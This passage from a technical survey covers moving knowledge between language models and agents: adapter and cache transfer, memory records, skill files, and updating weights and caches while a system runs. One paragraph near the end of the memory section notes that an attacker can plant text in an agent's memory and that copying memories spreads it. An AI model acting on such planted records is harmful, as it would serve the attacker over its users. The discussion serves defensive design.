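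*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) transfers steering vectors between two models with a linear map, fitted on the vectors that each model uses to score output tokens. Steering vectors from the 1-billion and 3-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 influenced the 8-billion version, usually in the same way as its own vectors. The method requires the two models' output vectors to have similar geometry, which is more likely within a family such as Llama 3 than between unrelated models.

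A weight matrix needs a translation on both sides, as in $P\tau_A P^\top$. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) does this for image models with different pre-training. Task vectors for all the weights transferred less well than those limited to attention embeddings or LoRA matrices. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) covers models of different widths, but both models still need the same basic design. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) includes a text test that moves adapters between two versions of TinyLlama. Both versions are checkpoints from one training run, so success there is weak evidence about transfer between models with separate origins.

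Another approach trains one system to serve several host models. About 90 per cent or more of the *Internalizer* hypernetwork is independent of the host, and only thin input and output layers are specific to each model. Devine and colleagues trained it on small models before moving it to the large one. They also describe PorTAL, which learns a task once and refits a thin layer for each new model. On models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, PorTAL achieved about 98 per cent of the improvement that a newly trained LoRA gives.

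In *Doc-to-LoRA*, a hypernetwork trained only on text took activations from gemma-3-4b-it, which can process images, and generated adapters for the text-only gemma-2-2b-it. With adapters generated from photographs, gemma-2-2b-it chose the right label out of ten for 75.0 per cent of images, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The adapters must have carried information that the model had no other way to obtain. This arrangement reduced accuracy on text, with the relative score on SQuAD falling from 81.4 to 70.5 per cent.

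### Passing a cache to another model

Fu and colleagues use trained networks to combine the caches of two models that have read the same question. For each layer $n$, a network $F_n$ takes the receiving model's cache $C_n$ and the matching layer of the other model's cache, $C^S$, and computes an addition:

$$C'_n = C_n + F_n\big(C_n,\, C^S_{G(n)}\big)$$

$G(n)$ is the layer matched with $n$. A learned gate can switch the addition off for a layer. Training uses 500,000 examples and changes only the fusing networks, while both language models stay frozen. The table gives average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. The receiver is always Qwen3-0.6B.

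| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0 |
| Receiver after ordinary fine-tuning | 41.5 |
| Written message from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6 |
| Fused with the cache of a second Qwen3-0.6B | 46.4 |
| Fused with the cache of Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.0 |
| Own cache replaced by a projection of the other model's | 20.7 |

A fused cache beat a written message and was faster, taking 0.45 seconds per question on one benchmark instead of 1.6. But fusing in the cache of a second copy of the receiver, which has no new knowledge to add, produced about 9.5 of the 11 points gained, and using a different model added about 1.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the fusing networks, which have 478 million weights in the main version, nearly as many as the models they connect. There was no comparable training for written messages, so the comparison is less favourable to text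 than it could be.

Since both models see the question, these tests don't measure whether a cache can deliver something the receiver lacks. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) tested that case. When the receiver lacked the content it needed, passing it the right cache instead of one with mismatched content raised accuracy by 88 to 89 percentage points. When the prompt contained the same content as text, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly with either cache.

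In the preprint *Close Enough is Nowhere Near*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) also gave one side information that the other lacked. One instance of Qwen2.5-1.5B read a passage containing the answer to a question, and a second instance read the same passage with the answer blanked out. The second instance was right 18.0 per cent of the time unaided, compared with 66.5 per cent after reading the full passage. Eight methods replaced its cache with one derived from the first instance or selected from stored keys, and accuracy ranged from 0 to 20.0 per cent. When the second instance kept its own cache and could also attend to the first instance's cache, accuracy rose to 55.5 per cent without training. A small adapter on its queries raised this to 69.5 per cent.

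Similarity measures were misleading in these tests. Random noise that left the cache with a cosine similarity of 0.995 to the original reduced accuracy to 0.5 per cent, while a genuine cache from the full passage, with a similarity of 0.9949, gave 44.5 per cent. Damaging just one of the 28 layers cut accuracy from 66.5 to 3.0 per cent.

Deng and colleagues attribute this to the competition between keys in attention. If two tokens score 100 and 99, attention gives them 73 and 27 per cent of the weight. If a small error lowers the higher score by 2 per cent, to 98, the proportions reverse and the model draws mainly on the wrong token. An error of the same size in another direction might not change the order. This explanation is plausible and fits the data, but those measurements come from one small model and one kind of short factual question.

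The negative result is also limited, because none of the eight methods fitted its translation to the cache that the receiver would have computed from the full passage. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) did train against the receiver's own states in *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*. Their system has several translators and a router that selects among them for each token. Choosing which layers to translate involves a trade-off, because an error in an early layer passes through many later ones, while an error in a late layer has few layers after it to correct it. After translation, a replay step reconstructs the receiver's cache for the context.

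They tested all pairings of Llama-3.2 3B, Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 4B. When the two models differed, accuracy on three sets of closed questions averaged 57.6 per cent, or 95 per cent of the receivers' accuracy when they read the text themselves. The best earlier method reached 39.1 per cent. The average similarity to the receiver's own cache was 0.98. Random noise had disabled Deng and colleagues' reader at a higher similarity than this. The two figures come from different models and set-ups, but they suggest that the direction of the errors matters more than their size.

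Translation did poorly on some tests, which the average doesn't show. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, Llama scored 71.7 per cent when it read the text itself and 44.3 per cent with a cache translated from Gemma. On questions whose answers are phrases in the text, translated caches scored 20.6 per cent higher than native reading. A faithful copy shouldn't beat the original, so the translators have probably also learned something about the expected form of an answer. The results support the claim that learned translation works between small models as a complete trained system, including the replay step, but they don't show that an arbitrary model can use another's cache.

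### Interference between transfers

Each transfer may work alone and still fail in combination. If one task vector raises a weight by 0.12 and another lowers it by 0.10, their sum raises it by 0.02, and neither task gets the change it needs. With two adapters attached, the host computes

$$(W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)\,x = Wx + B_1A_1x + B_2A_2x$$

for every input. An input meant for the first adapter also receives $B_2A_2x$, which is zero only if $A_2$ or $B_2$ removes it. Averaging the adapters' matrices separately is worse, because it creates products that nobody trained:

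$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} = \tfrac14\big(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\big)$$

Stacking the matrices, as Doc-to-LoRA does with chunks of a document, avoids the mixed products but can still count shared content several times. If every adapter includes the same general correction to the model's behaviour, stacking ten chunks applies it ten times. The *Internalizer* therefore generates the shared correction once, as a separate block, so the other blocks contain only what is specific to the text. *Latent Merger* (2026), a preprint, merges the documents' compressed codes inside the hypernetwork, before any adapter exists, and decodes the result into one LoRA.

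A system can also choose adapters for each input instead of merging them all. *LoRAWeaver* (2026), another preprint, compares several ways of choosing and combining adapters on Llama 2. On most of its tasks that turn structured data into text, the single adapter trained for the task scored higher than the automatic methods. An operator who knows which adapter a request needs should probably load only that one.

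Caches have an advantage here because attention can ignore entries that don't match a query. *Cartridges* reports that a model can answer questions over several separately trained caches placed one after another. But irrelevant entries still compete for attention. Deng and colleagues gave their reader the caches of several instances, only one of which had read the answer. Without training, accuracy fell below the reader's unaided 18.0 per cent once there were four caches. With the trained queries, it fell from 78.5 per cent with one cache to 39.5 per cent with eight.

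## Copying readable memories between agents

A memory record avoids the translation problem because it is text. Any capable language model can read the line "test server: port 9090", whatever its weights are, and a user can copy the line without access to the model. In the survey *Generative to Agentic AI*, Schneider (2025) says that today's agents learn over the long term mostly through changes to their instructions, because continuously changing a model's weights is still unstable.

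### One record, from log to prompt

Suppose a coding agent spends an hour on a Python project whose tests fail with the error "connection refused". It edits the tests, restarts the server and finally finds in the server's configuration that the port has moved from 8080 to 9090. The harness could save that hour in at least three forms:

- **Raw log:** every command the agent ran, with its output, including the attempts that failed.
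- **Concrete fix:** "In `tests/settings.py`, set the port to 9090."
- **General lesson:** "When a connection is refused, read the server's configuration before editing the client."

A second agent later meets the same error in a JavaScript project. The log contains Python commands, and the fix refers to a file that doesn't exist there and probably the wrong port, but the lesson still applies. For an agent returning to the original project, the fix is the most useful of the three, because with only the lesson it would have to look up the port number that the first agent had already found.

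To make a record retrievable, the software usually passes it through an embedding model, or embedder, which turns a text into a vector. It saves this vector with the record as an index. When a new task arrives, the software turns a description of the task into a vector $q$ and compares it with each record's vector $m$ by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,m) = \frac{q\cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

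It then puts the text of the highest-scoring records into the model's context.

Moving a memory record to another product is harder than copying its text, because memory systems have no common format. According to *memorywire* (2026), a proposal for such a format, mem0 files its records by user, Letta files its archive by agent, and each has its own rules for creating and deleting records. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) calls for benchmarks that test whether a memory still works, and whether its access rules still hold, after a move.

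Consumer assistants store memories in different formats, so users transfer them by having the old assistant write them out as prose. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* tells users to copy a prompt from Gemini, paste it into the other assistant, and paste the reply back into Gemini. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes the same method for Claude and suggests switching ChatGPT to its Thinking mode first to get a more thorough summary. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* also explains how to export memories from Claude for backup or migration. Because the old model writes a new summary for the export, it can omit or distort memories that were stored correctly.

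*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) warns that replacing the embedder can make old records impossible to find, because new queries and old records may no longer share a vector space. If the old embedder placed both a record and a matching query at (0.8, 0.6), their similarity was 1. If the new embedder places the same query at (−0.6, 0.8), its similarity to the stored record is 0, even though the record's text hasn't changed. The operator can fix this by embedding all the stored texts again with the new embedder.

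### Memory Transfer Learning

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested whether records from one kind of programming help with another. They used six benchmarks: competition problems (LiveCodeBench), exercises in several languages (Aider Polyglot), repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2), replication of scientific results (ReplicationBench) and machine-learning research (MLGym-Bench). The procedure had four steps:

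1. An agent attempts the tasks, and a language model judges whether each attempt succeeded.
2. A language model turns the attempts into records, following different instructions for successes and failures.
3. For the benchmark under test, the researchers build a pool of records from all the other benchmarks and none from its own.
4. The software retrieves the three most similar records for each task and places them in the system prompt before the agent starts.

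In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did all of this work inside mini-swe-agent, a coding harness. The baseline was the same agent without memory. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved for each of four record formats.

| Format | Contents | Solved in at least one of three attempts | Solved per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 52.3 | 43.5 |
| Trajectory | Task, commands and their output | 53.4 | 43.8 |
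| Workflow | A goal and a reusable series of commands | 53.8 | 44.9 |
| Summary | What happened, and why it worked or failed | 54.6 | 45.1 |
| Insight | A general lesson that names no particular files | 56.0 | 45.4 |

Insights gave the largest improvement. They raised the share of tasks solved within three attempts by 3.7 points, but the success rate per attempt by only 1.9 points. The published scores are consistent with about 491 tasks in total, of which the agent solved 257 without memory and 275 with insights. They also imply that MLGym-Bench had only 12 tasks, so its gain of 8.3 points, the largest on any of the six benchmarks, came from one extra task. The score on ReplicationBench rose from 11.1 to 18.9 per cent, and the score on Aider Polyglot did not change. Using insights they had generated themselves, DeepSeek V3.2 gained 2.6 points over three attempts and Qwen3-Coder gained 1.8.

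On three of the benchmarks, Kim and colleagues also compared their method with two earlier memory systems. The agent averaged 58.4 per cent without memory and 63.0 per cent with their pool of 431 records. It averaged 60.1 per cent with ReasoningBank, which used 97 records from the benchmark under test, and 61.3 per cent with AgentKB, which used 5,899 records, mostly from general reasoning tasks.

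The records mainly transferred working habits. GPT-5 sorted the cases in which insights had turned failure into success, and it attributed only 5.5 per cent of the gains to a borrowed algorithm. In one case, the agent failed to repair Django, a web framework, without memory. When given an insight about writing short tests to check small fixes, which came from a competition problem, it made a different change and succeeded.

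The raw logs did more harm, lowering the score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 31.5 to 27.0 per cent and leading to one fewer task solved in MLGym-Bench. One log from a house-price exercise contained a script that passed the argument `sparse=False` to a library that no longer accepted it. An agent that used the log as a template for another task ended with an error. Another agent succeeded after it received an insight from the same benchmark, which was to inspect the evaluation code and allow for changes in libraries.

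More abstract records could also mislead agents. An agent writing a C++ program retrieved a workflow for creating a single file in R, a statistical language, then overwrote the project's existing files without checking their structure. Another agent, tasked with improving the training of a maze-navigating agent, retrieved an insight about checking that the necessary files exist before a compute-heavy run. It treated this as a reason to do only a short trial run. Kim and colleagues also found agents that trusted their own superficial tests and overlooked the task's formal requirements.

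The researchers conclude that abstraction determines how well a memory transfers. The comparison between formats is only partial evidence for this, because the software searched for logs by comparing task descriptions but searched for the other formats using a short plan the model had written. A better test kept the format fixed and compared the most general 30 per cent of insights with the most task-specific 30 per cent. Scores were 53.4 per cent with the general insights and 52.3 per cent with the specific ones, a small difference in the expected direction.

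Inside a single codebase, specific records can be more valuable. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied projects with unwritten conventions. In one project, the search code wraps each query in a template before embedding it, so the indexing code has to use the same template. If an agent omits it, the program runs without error but retrieves the wrong things. To find such rules, PRAXIS hides the bodies of existing functions, has the agent rewrite them, and compares the outputs of the two versions. It turns the differences into records attached to the relevant functions.

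With DeepSeek V3.2, the agent OpenHands solved 19.1 per cent of tasks unaided and 32.1 per cent with these records. SWE-Exp, a system that reuses experience from earlier attempts, solved 7.8 per cent, less than the base model's 10.7 per cent. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to overly general advice and partly to the lack of checks on its quality. They did not separate the two causes, but the result fits the port example, where the concrete fix is the most useful record while the agent stays in the same project.

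### Records from a different model

Readable text can still suit one model better than another. When Kim and colleagues exchanged insights between models, the average score per attempt on three benchmarks never fell below the score without memory. GPT-5 mini's average rose from 51.5 per cent without memory to 54.3 with its own insights, 52.8 with Qwen3-Coder's and 51.8 with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek also did better with its own insights, while Qwen3-Coder gained equally from its own and GPT-5 mini's.

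In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that one model's records can make another perform worse. They tested two older open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Records based on the larger model's work lowered the smaller model's score from 52.2 to 50.6 per cent on a mathematics test and from 42.7 to 34.1 per cent on a programming test, but raised it by about a point on two other tests. Records from the smaller model's own work raised its mathematics score to 60.0 per cent. Chang and colleagues think that a record mixes useful knowledge with the habits of the model that produced it, such as a preferred way to solve equations.

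Their remedy is to have both models attempt the same task. A language model then compares a preferred attempt, normally a correct one, with the others and writes a rule that says what to do and what to avoid. Each rule is labelled with the type of task and the two models, so the software can give an agent rules from comparisons that involved its own model. These rules raised the smaller model's average over the four tests from 57.1 to 71.6 per cent. Comparing several attempts by the smaller model alone raised it to 67.5 per cent, so the second model accounts for only about 4 of the 14.5 points gained. More than half of the gain came from the programming test on which the larger model's records had done harm.

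Another approach rewrites records for each reader. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rosetta Memory*, trained one language model to write records and another to present them, with both receiving a description of the model they serve. For an observation $o_t$, an action $a_t$, a memory $M_t$ and the current model $\ell_t$,

$$m_t = f_{\text{write}}(o_t, a_t, \ell_t) \qquad\qquad \tilde m_t = f_{\text{read}}(o_t, M_t, \ell_t)$$

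where $m_t$ is the new record and $\tilde m_t$ is the text that enters the prompt. Yang and colleagues report better results than existing memory methods on three sets of multi-step questions, including with models that they left out of training. The test sets were small, with 159, 67 and 62 questions. Rewriting does not help automatically. When Kim and colleagues simply prompted a model to adapt retrieved records to the coding task, the agent scored 60.8 per cent, compared with 63.0 when it received them unchanged.

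### Skill files

People also write procedures, such as skills, for agents to reuse. A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains a name, a short description and instructions. The folder sometimes also includes scripts or reference material. If a script carries out the procedure, installing the skill injects code into the harness as well as transferring memory.

The harness loads a skill in stages. According to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), it first places only the name and description in the context, which takes about 100 tokens per skill. If the model selects a skill as relevant, the harness loads the instructions, which should take fewer than 5,000 tokens. The model then opens other files as needed. *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) found that loading in stages was slower than loading every skill in full, but used fewer tokens and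 was more reliable.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of skills on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and harness. Experts selected the skills for each task, and reviewers rejected any skills that gave away an answer. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (9.7) and software engineering (11.6). This pattern fits the idea that skills help most in areas where the model learned least from training.

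The harness affected the results even when the model and the skills stayed the same. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.0 per cent of tasks in Claude Code and 42.1 per cent in OpenHands. With skills, it passed 61.2 per cent in Claude Code and 53.1 per cent in OpenHands. An operator who moves a skill to another harness therefore can't assume it will help as much there.

In three combinations, an agent wrote its own skills for a task and then attempted the task with only those skills. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, partly because the agents never opened some of the files and partly because other files contained mistakes stated confidently. Writing the files also took effort away from the task. The insights in *Memory Transfer Learning* may have helped where these skills did not because they came from finished attempts, while the skills were written in advance.

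The SkillsBench average is also closer to a best case than to everyday use. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillBuffBench* that agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, and that a person had already chosen the relevant skills. A deployed agent has to find the right skill among many irrelevant ones, and may also have memory from earlier sessions that covers the same procedure. Their benchmark will test both conditions, but they have published only the design so far.

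Quality control is weak too. Hong (2026) found in *From Anatomy to Smells* that over 99 per cent of real skill files depart from at least one recommended writing practice, and that authors rarely correct these faults later. Such a departure doesn't prove that a skill fails. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examines failures by comparing runs to trace how a loaded skill changed an agent's code, checks and costs.

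### Belief injection

Ordinary records affect an agent only after the software retrieves them. Dumbrava (2025), in *Belief Injection for Epistemic Control in Linguistic State Space*, proposes inserting statements directly into what an agent currently believes. This is a theoretical design, and it assumes an agent unlike today's, whose whole belief state is an organised set of sentences, $\phi = \{\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots\}$. Each sentence belongs to a sector, such as perception, planning or reflection, and has a level of abstraction. The simplest form of injection adds a sentence to the set:

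$$\phi_{\text{new}} = \phi_{\text{current}} \cup \{\varphi_{\text{inj}}\}$$

If the agent already believes that the test server uses port 8080, adding "the test server uses port 9090" leaves it with both beliefs. What Dumbrava calls direct injection therefore passes the sentence through an assimilation operator, $A$:

$$\phi_{\text{new}} = A(\phi_{\text{current}}, \{\varphi_{\text{inj}}\})$$

This operator should determine how the new sentence relates to existing beliefs, resolve contradictions and work out some of the consequences. A copied NARS memory would already include the results of this work, unlike an injected sentence. Dumbrava suggests injecting goals, prohibitions, corrections, rules of thumb and prompts for self-examination. Engineers could direct a statement at a particular sector, and anyone could read it afterwards.

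Most of the difficulty is in building $A$. In a current agent, the closest equivalent is a line in a file that the harness always loads, such as CLAUDE.md, and the language model has to assimilate the line when it reads it. Much of what the model acts on is in its weights and can't be captured in a list of sentences, so adding a sentence doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave as if it believed the sentence.

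### Ignored, outdated and untraceable records

An agent often doesn't know that it needs a record. In the document-search example, nothing in the program suggested that a template was missing, so the agent had no reason to look for one. PRAXIS therefore adds a record to the result of a tool call whenever the agent searches, opens or edits the relevant function. When Jiang and colleagues replaced this with similarity search, the share of tasks solved fell from 32.1 to 28.2 per cent. Even with automatic delivery, the agent used the records in only 82 per cent of 50 sampled tasks.

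A retrieved record also has to override what the model learned in training every time it is used. The weights may still favour 8080 even though the note gives 9090. A single statement reliably overrode training in the short prompts that Youssef and colleagues tested, but it may be less reliable in a long coding session, where the note is one line among thousands.

If the port changes again, a store that holds notes for 8080, 9090 and the new port needs dates or some other way to choose between them. Each PRAXIS record has four fields: the situation in which it applies, its content, the evidence for it, and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. In the version that learns during use, a record's confidence becomes $1-\beta(1-c)$ after a task that benefits from it and $\beta c$ after a failed task that received it, with $\beta = 0.8$. A record at 0.7 rises to 0.76 or falls to 0.56. PRAXIS delivers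 only records at 0.7 or above, so one failure withdraws this record, even if the agent failed for an unrelated reason.

PRAXIS also merges records that have the same meaning, and raises their confidence to

$$c_{\text{merged}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - c_i)$$

Two records with confidence 0.7 merge into one with confidence 0.91. This is reasonable if the agent learned the same thing twice from separate work. But if a store imported one mistaken note by two routes, the formula would raise the note's confidence without any new evidence.

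To prevent that, the store has to track where each record came from (its provenance). *MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a shared store in which every entry has an identifier, an owner, a rule about who may read it, references to its sources and parent records, and optionally a label for how far to trust it. A reader can't tell from an entry's text alone whether someone has since withdrawn its source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, adds that a system should also record when an entry is valid, whether it conflicts with others, and which later claims and actions it influenced. Exporting the memory as a pasted summary would lose most of these details.

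An attacker who can place text in an agent's memory may be able to influence its later tasks, and copying the memory spreads the planted text to other agents. A false record can look just like a useful one, so a recipient needs to know where each record came from and limit how unverified records can affect its actions.

If the port note is wrong, anyone with access to the store can read it and usually delete it, unlike a fact in the weights. However, *memorywire* reports that Cognee, one of the systems it compares, does not reveal its internal record identifiers through its public interface for adding data, so outside software cannot delete a single record. Deletion also leaves any copies in other agents' stores, and the effects of anything the agent has already done with the note may persist.

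## Applying a change while the system runs

The simplest way to edit an AI system is to stop it, make the change and start it again. That is inconvenient if a coding agent is three hours into a repair, or if a service has users at all hours. Programmers of telephone switches and web servers faced this problem decades ago. Their work on it, called dynamic software updating, is a model that also works for AI agents.

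### Code, state and a conversion between them

Makris and Bazzi, in *Immediate Multi-Threaded Dynamic Software Updates Using Stack Reconstruction*, treat a running program as a pair $(\Pi, s)$. $\Pi$ is the code, and $s$ is the state, meaning the values in memory and the point the program has reached. An update pauses the program, converts the state with a function $S$, and resumes with the new code:

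$$(\Pi,\, s) \;\longrightarrow\; (\Pi_{\text{new}},\, S(s))$$

The UpStare system generates a default $S$. If a new version adds a field to a record, the default copies the old fields and leaves the programmer to fill in the new one.

An update can run without an error and still leave the program in a state that the new code cannot handle correctly. *A formal framework for on-line software version change* (Gupta, Jalote and Barua, 1996) therefore defines an update as valid if the updated program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached by running from the beginning. The paper also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an update meets this condition.

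No procedure can decide for every update whether it is valid, because such a procedure could also decide whether any computation ever finishes, which is impossible. Suppose the new program starts with an arbitrary computation and enters a state X, where it stays, only if the computation finishes. If $S$ puts the running program directly into X, the update is valid only if the new program could have reached X by itself, which requires the computation to finish. Gupta and colleagues found conditions that guarantee validity for some programs, but in general a person has to judge whether the conversion is right.

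Hayden, Magill and colleagues (2012) used a file server to show problems with the definition in *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates*. A new release of the server limited the number of connections from one computer. If the update keeps existing connections that exceed the limit, and they stay open, the server never reaches a state the new version could have reached, so the update counts as invalid, while an update that disconnects everyone counts as valid. They propose that programmers instead write down what a user should observe, for example that a value saved before the update is still there afterwards. For an agent, a similar requirement could be that it still knows a port number it was given before the update.

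Timing matters as much as the conversion. A web server might count each request when reading it, while its new version counts the request later, when fetching the file. If the update arrives between the two steps, the server counts that request twice. Hayden, Smith and colleagues give this example in *Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety using Systematic Testing*. They applied real updates to three server programs at every distinct moment during a set of tests. With no limits on timing, 13 per cent of 14.2 million tests failed. None failed when they allowed updates only at the start of each program's main loops. These update points were 0.14 per cent of the moments at which an update would have worked, but the programs usually reached one within a millisecond.

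### An agent halfway through a task

For an AI agent, $\Pi$ includes the harness code, the weights and any adapters. The state includes the conversation, the attention cache, the memory records and any tool call that hasn't returned. An update could go as follows:

1. The service holds back new requests and lets the current tool call finish.
2. It loads the new weights, adapter or harness code.
3. It keeps, recomputes or discards the attention cache.
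4. It converts the memory records, if their format has changed.
5. It resumes the conversation with the new version.

The obvious update point is the top of the agent's loop, just before the harness calls the model again. This is less safe than it is for the web server, because the web server handles a whole request in one pass through its loop, while an agent's task takes many passes. Suppose the agent has changed the port in a settings file and plans to restart the test server next. The new harness restarts the server automatically after every settings change, so it no longer offers a restart tool. If the update comes after the agent changes the port but before it restarts the server, nothing restarts the server. The engineer can wait to update until the task is finished, or have the conversion add a line to the conversation explaining what has changed.

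Loading weights takes time because the files are large. *When Shards Fly* (2026), a preprint on sending newly trained weights to the machines that generate text, cites a measurement in which processors spent up to 27 per cent of a production run waiting for such transfers. In its tests, updates in an 8-bit format were 1.90 times faster than in a 16-bit one. The machines don't read the weights during the transfer, so they never compute a token from a mixture of two versions. The scaling factors of an 8-bit attention cache depend on the weights, so *FP8-RL* (2026) recalibrates them after each update. An adapter is much smaller to send but raises the same questions about the cache.

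Memory records must be converted whenever the new harness requires something that the old records lack. If it requires a start date for every record, a script can copy the text "test server: port 9090", but someone has to decide what date to give it, because today's date would make an old note look recent.

### Why an old cache doesn't fit new weights

After an update, the cache still holds keys and values that the old weights computed, while the new weights compute the queries. Suppose an update halves the matrix that makes queries and doubles the one that makes keys. If the model recomputes everything, it behaves as before, because the dot product of query and key stays the same. If it uses the old cache, the queries are halved but the cached keys are not doubled, so every cached token's score is half what it should be. Two cached tokens that should score 4 and 0 would then score 2 and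 0, and their shares of the attention between them would change from 98 and 2 per cent to 88 and 12 per cent.

Multiplying the stored keys by 2 would repair this example, but real updates also change what each layer passes to the next. *CacheReforge* (Cao, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on adapters that change over time, sets out which cache entries go out of date. A change to a layer's key or value matrix affects the cache from that layer on. A change to its query matrix or MLP affects the cache only from the next layer on, because the layer computes its own keys and values without using either.

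An edit like ROME changes what an MLP layer outputs at the words "the test server". If those words are already in the conversation, the model doesn't process them again, and the cache still holds later layers' entries from before the edit. A model that continues from this old cache could keep answering 8080 until someone mentions the server again or the software recomputes the cache.

The operator gets no warning if the values in the arrays no longer match after a change of weights, because the arrays still have the right shape, as *KVShareArena* (2026) points out.

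### Finishing, recomputing or accepting the mismatch

An operator can let each conversation finish on the old version, which avoids any mismatch. But some conversations go on for days, and the service has to keep both sets of weights available until the last old conversation ends. If it has room for only one set, it must either turn new users away until then or keep accepting them on the old version, in which case the update may never happen. Makris and Bazzi describe the same dilemma for servers with long-lived connections.

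Recomputing the cache from the text makes it match the new weights, but requires processing the whole conversation again. In the preprint *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) measured how much time skipping this step saves. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 reused its predecessor's saved cache, the first token of its answer arrived 2.1 to 5.1 times sooner on three sets of questions about long texts. On a fourth set, with texts of about 1,700 tokens, it arrived later because fetching the saved cache took longer than processing the text again. For a short conversation, recomputing may therefore be both faster and more accurate.

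The third option is to keep the old cache and accept the mismatch. The best evidence for it comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a program scores them and a trainer adjusts the weights after every training step. Updates during generation are therefore routine.

### Updates in the middle of an answer

Conventionally, the machines that generate answers finish all of them before discarding their caches and loading the new weights. Answers vary greatly in length, so most processors end up waiting for the longest ones. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) removed the wait by checking for new weights between tokens. Generation pauses briefly while the weights arrive, then continues from the old cache, so the start of an answer can come from much older weights than its end.

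Researchers trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics problems with 128 H100 processors, using 48 for generating and 80 for training. Their system reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional system that took 32 training steps per round, the most it could take while remaining stable. The comparison is approximate because they estimated part of the conventional system's speed from runs on fewer processors.

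Piché and colleagues also tested the old caches directly, at three stages of training, on texts of up to 2,048 tokens that spanned as many as 32 updates. Answers generated with the old caches diverged only slightly more from the newest model's predictions than answers generated with a recomputed cache. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports a similar test on a coding agent with about 32,000 tokens of context and a cache ten updates old. The average KL divergence was 0.00072, which is tiny but 5.7 times the level of numerical noise.

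Other developers have adopted the method for full-scale training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports up to four times the throughput on the same hardware without a loss of accuracy. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), one answer can span several versions of the model. *Motif 3* (2026) also keeps the caches, but labels each answer with the version that generated it and discards answers that are more than one training step old.

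These results don't transfer easily to a service with users, who receive wrong answers without the kind of correction PipelineRL makes during training. Each training step in PipelineRL changes the weights very little, and the trainer corrects for the remaining mismatch. It weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it, capped at 5.

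Tao and colleagues tested the larger changes between released versions of a model. They filled a text with key-value records and asked the updated model for the value of one key. The table gives percentages for texts of 32,000 tokens, with 192 questions per model.

| Update | Accuracy with own cache | Accuracy with old version's cache | Correct answers lost by using the old cache |
|---|---|---|---|
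| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 86.5 | 90.6 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 25.5 | 31.3 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 55.2 | 13.0 | 78.3 |

The third row shows why average accuracy is a poor guide. The old cache raised Flash-0731's score by correcting 24 wrong answers, but it also made 13 of the 49 right answers wrong. Tao and colleagues suggest that larger models with better retrieval tolerate old caches better. Four updates are too few to establish this, especially since they probably changed the models by different amounts.

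Old caches also preserve the old model's behaviour. The untuned base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash got no answers right with its own cache, because it usually repeated the question instead of following the instruction to give only the value. With the tuned version's cache and its own weights unchanged, it answered 91 per cent of questions correctly on texts of 2,000 tokens. The cache evidently carried over the tuned model's handling of the instruction. An update meant to change how a model handles instructions could therefore have less effect on conversations already under way.

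An operator could convert the old cache instead of using it unchanged. Tao and colleagues tried this with a linear map fitted on sample texts. For V4-Flash, the map raised accuracy from 31.3 to 40.1 per cent at 32,000 tokens but lowered it from 65.1 to 59.4 per cent at 16,000. For V4.1-Flash at 512,000 tokens, the converted cache scored 40.1 per cent and the unconverted one 61.5.

### Recomputing only some layers

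Cao and colleagues looked for a way to restore the new model's behaviour with less computation. In tests with a LoRA adapter that kept changing, reusing old caches could erase most of the adapter's intended improvement. But for 37 of 72 kinds of update, the old cache was close enough to reuse unchanged. Another 18 needed only some of the affected layers recomputed, and 17 needed all of them.

To measure how much the remaining old layers matter, they refresh the cache one layer at a time and record how far each refresh moves the model's final scores. Let $T$ be the total of these movements for the layers still to be refreshed, and $\gamma$ the lead of the top-scoring token over the runner-up in a fully refreshed model. The top token is certain to stay the same if

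$$T < \frac{\gamma}{2}$$

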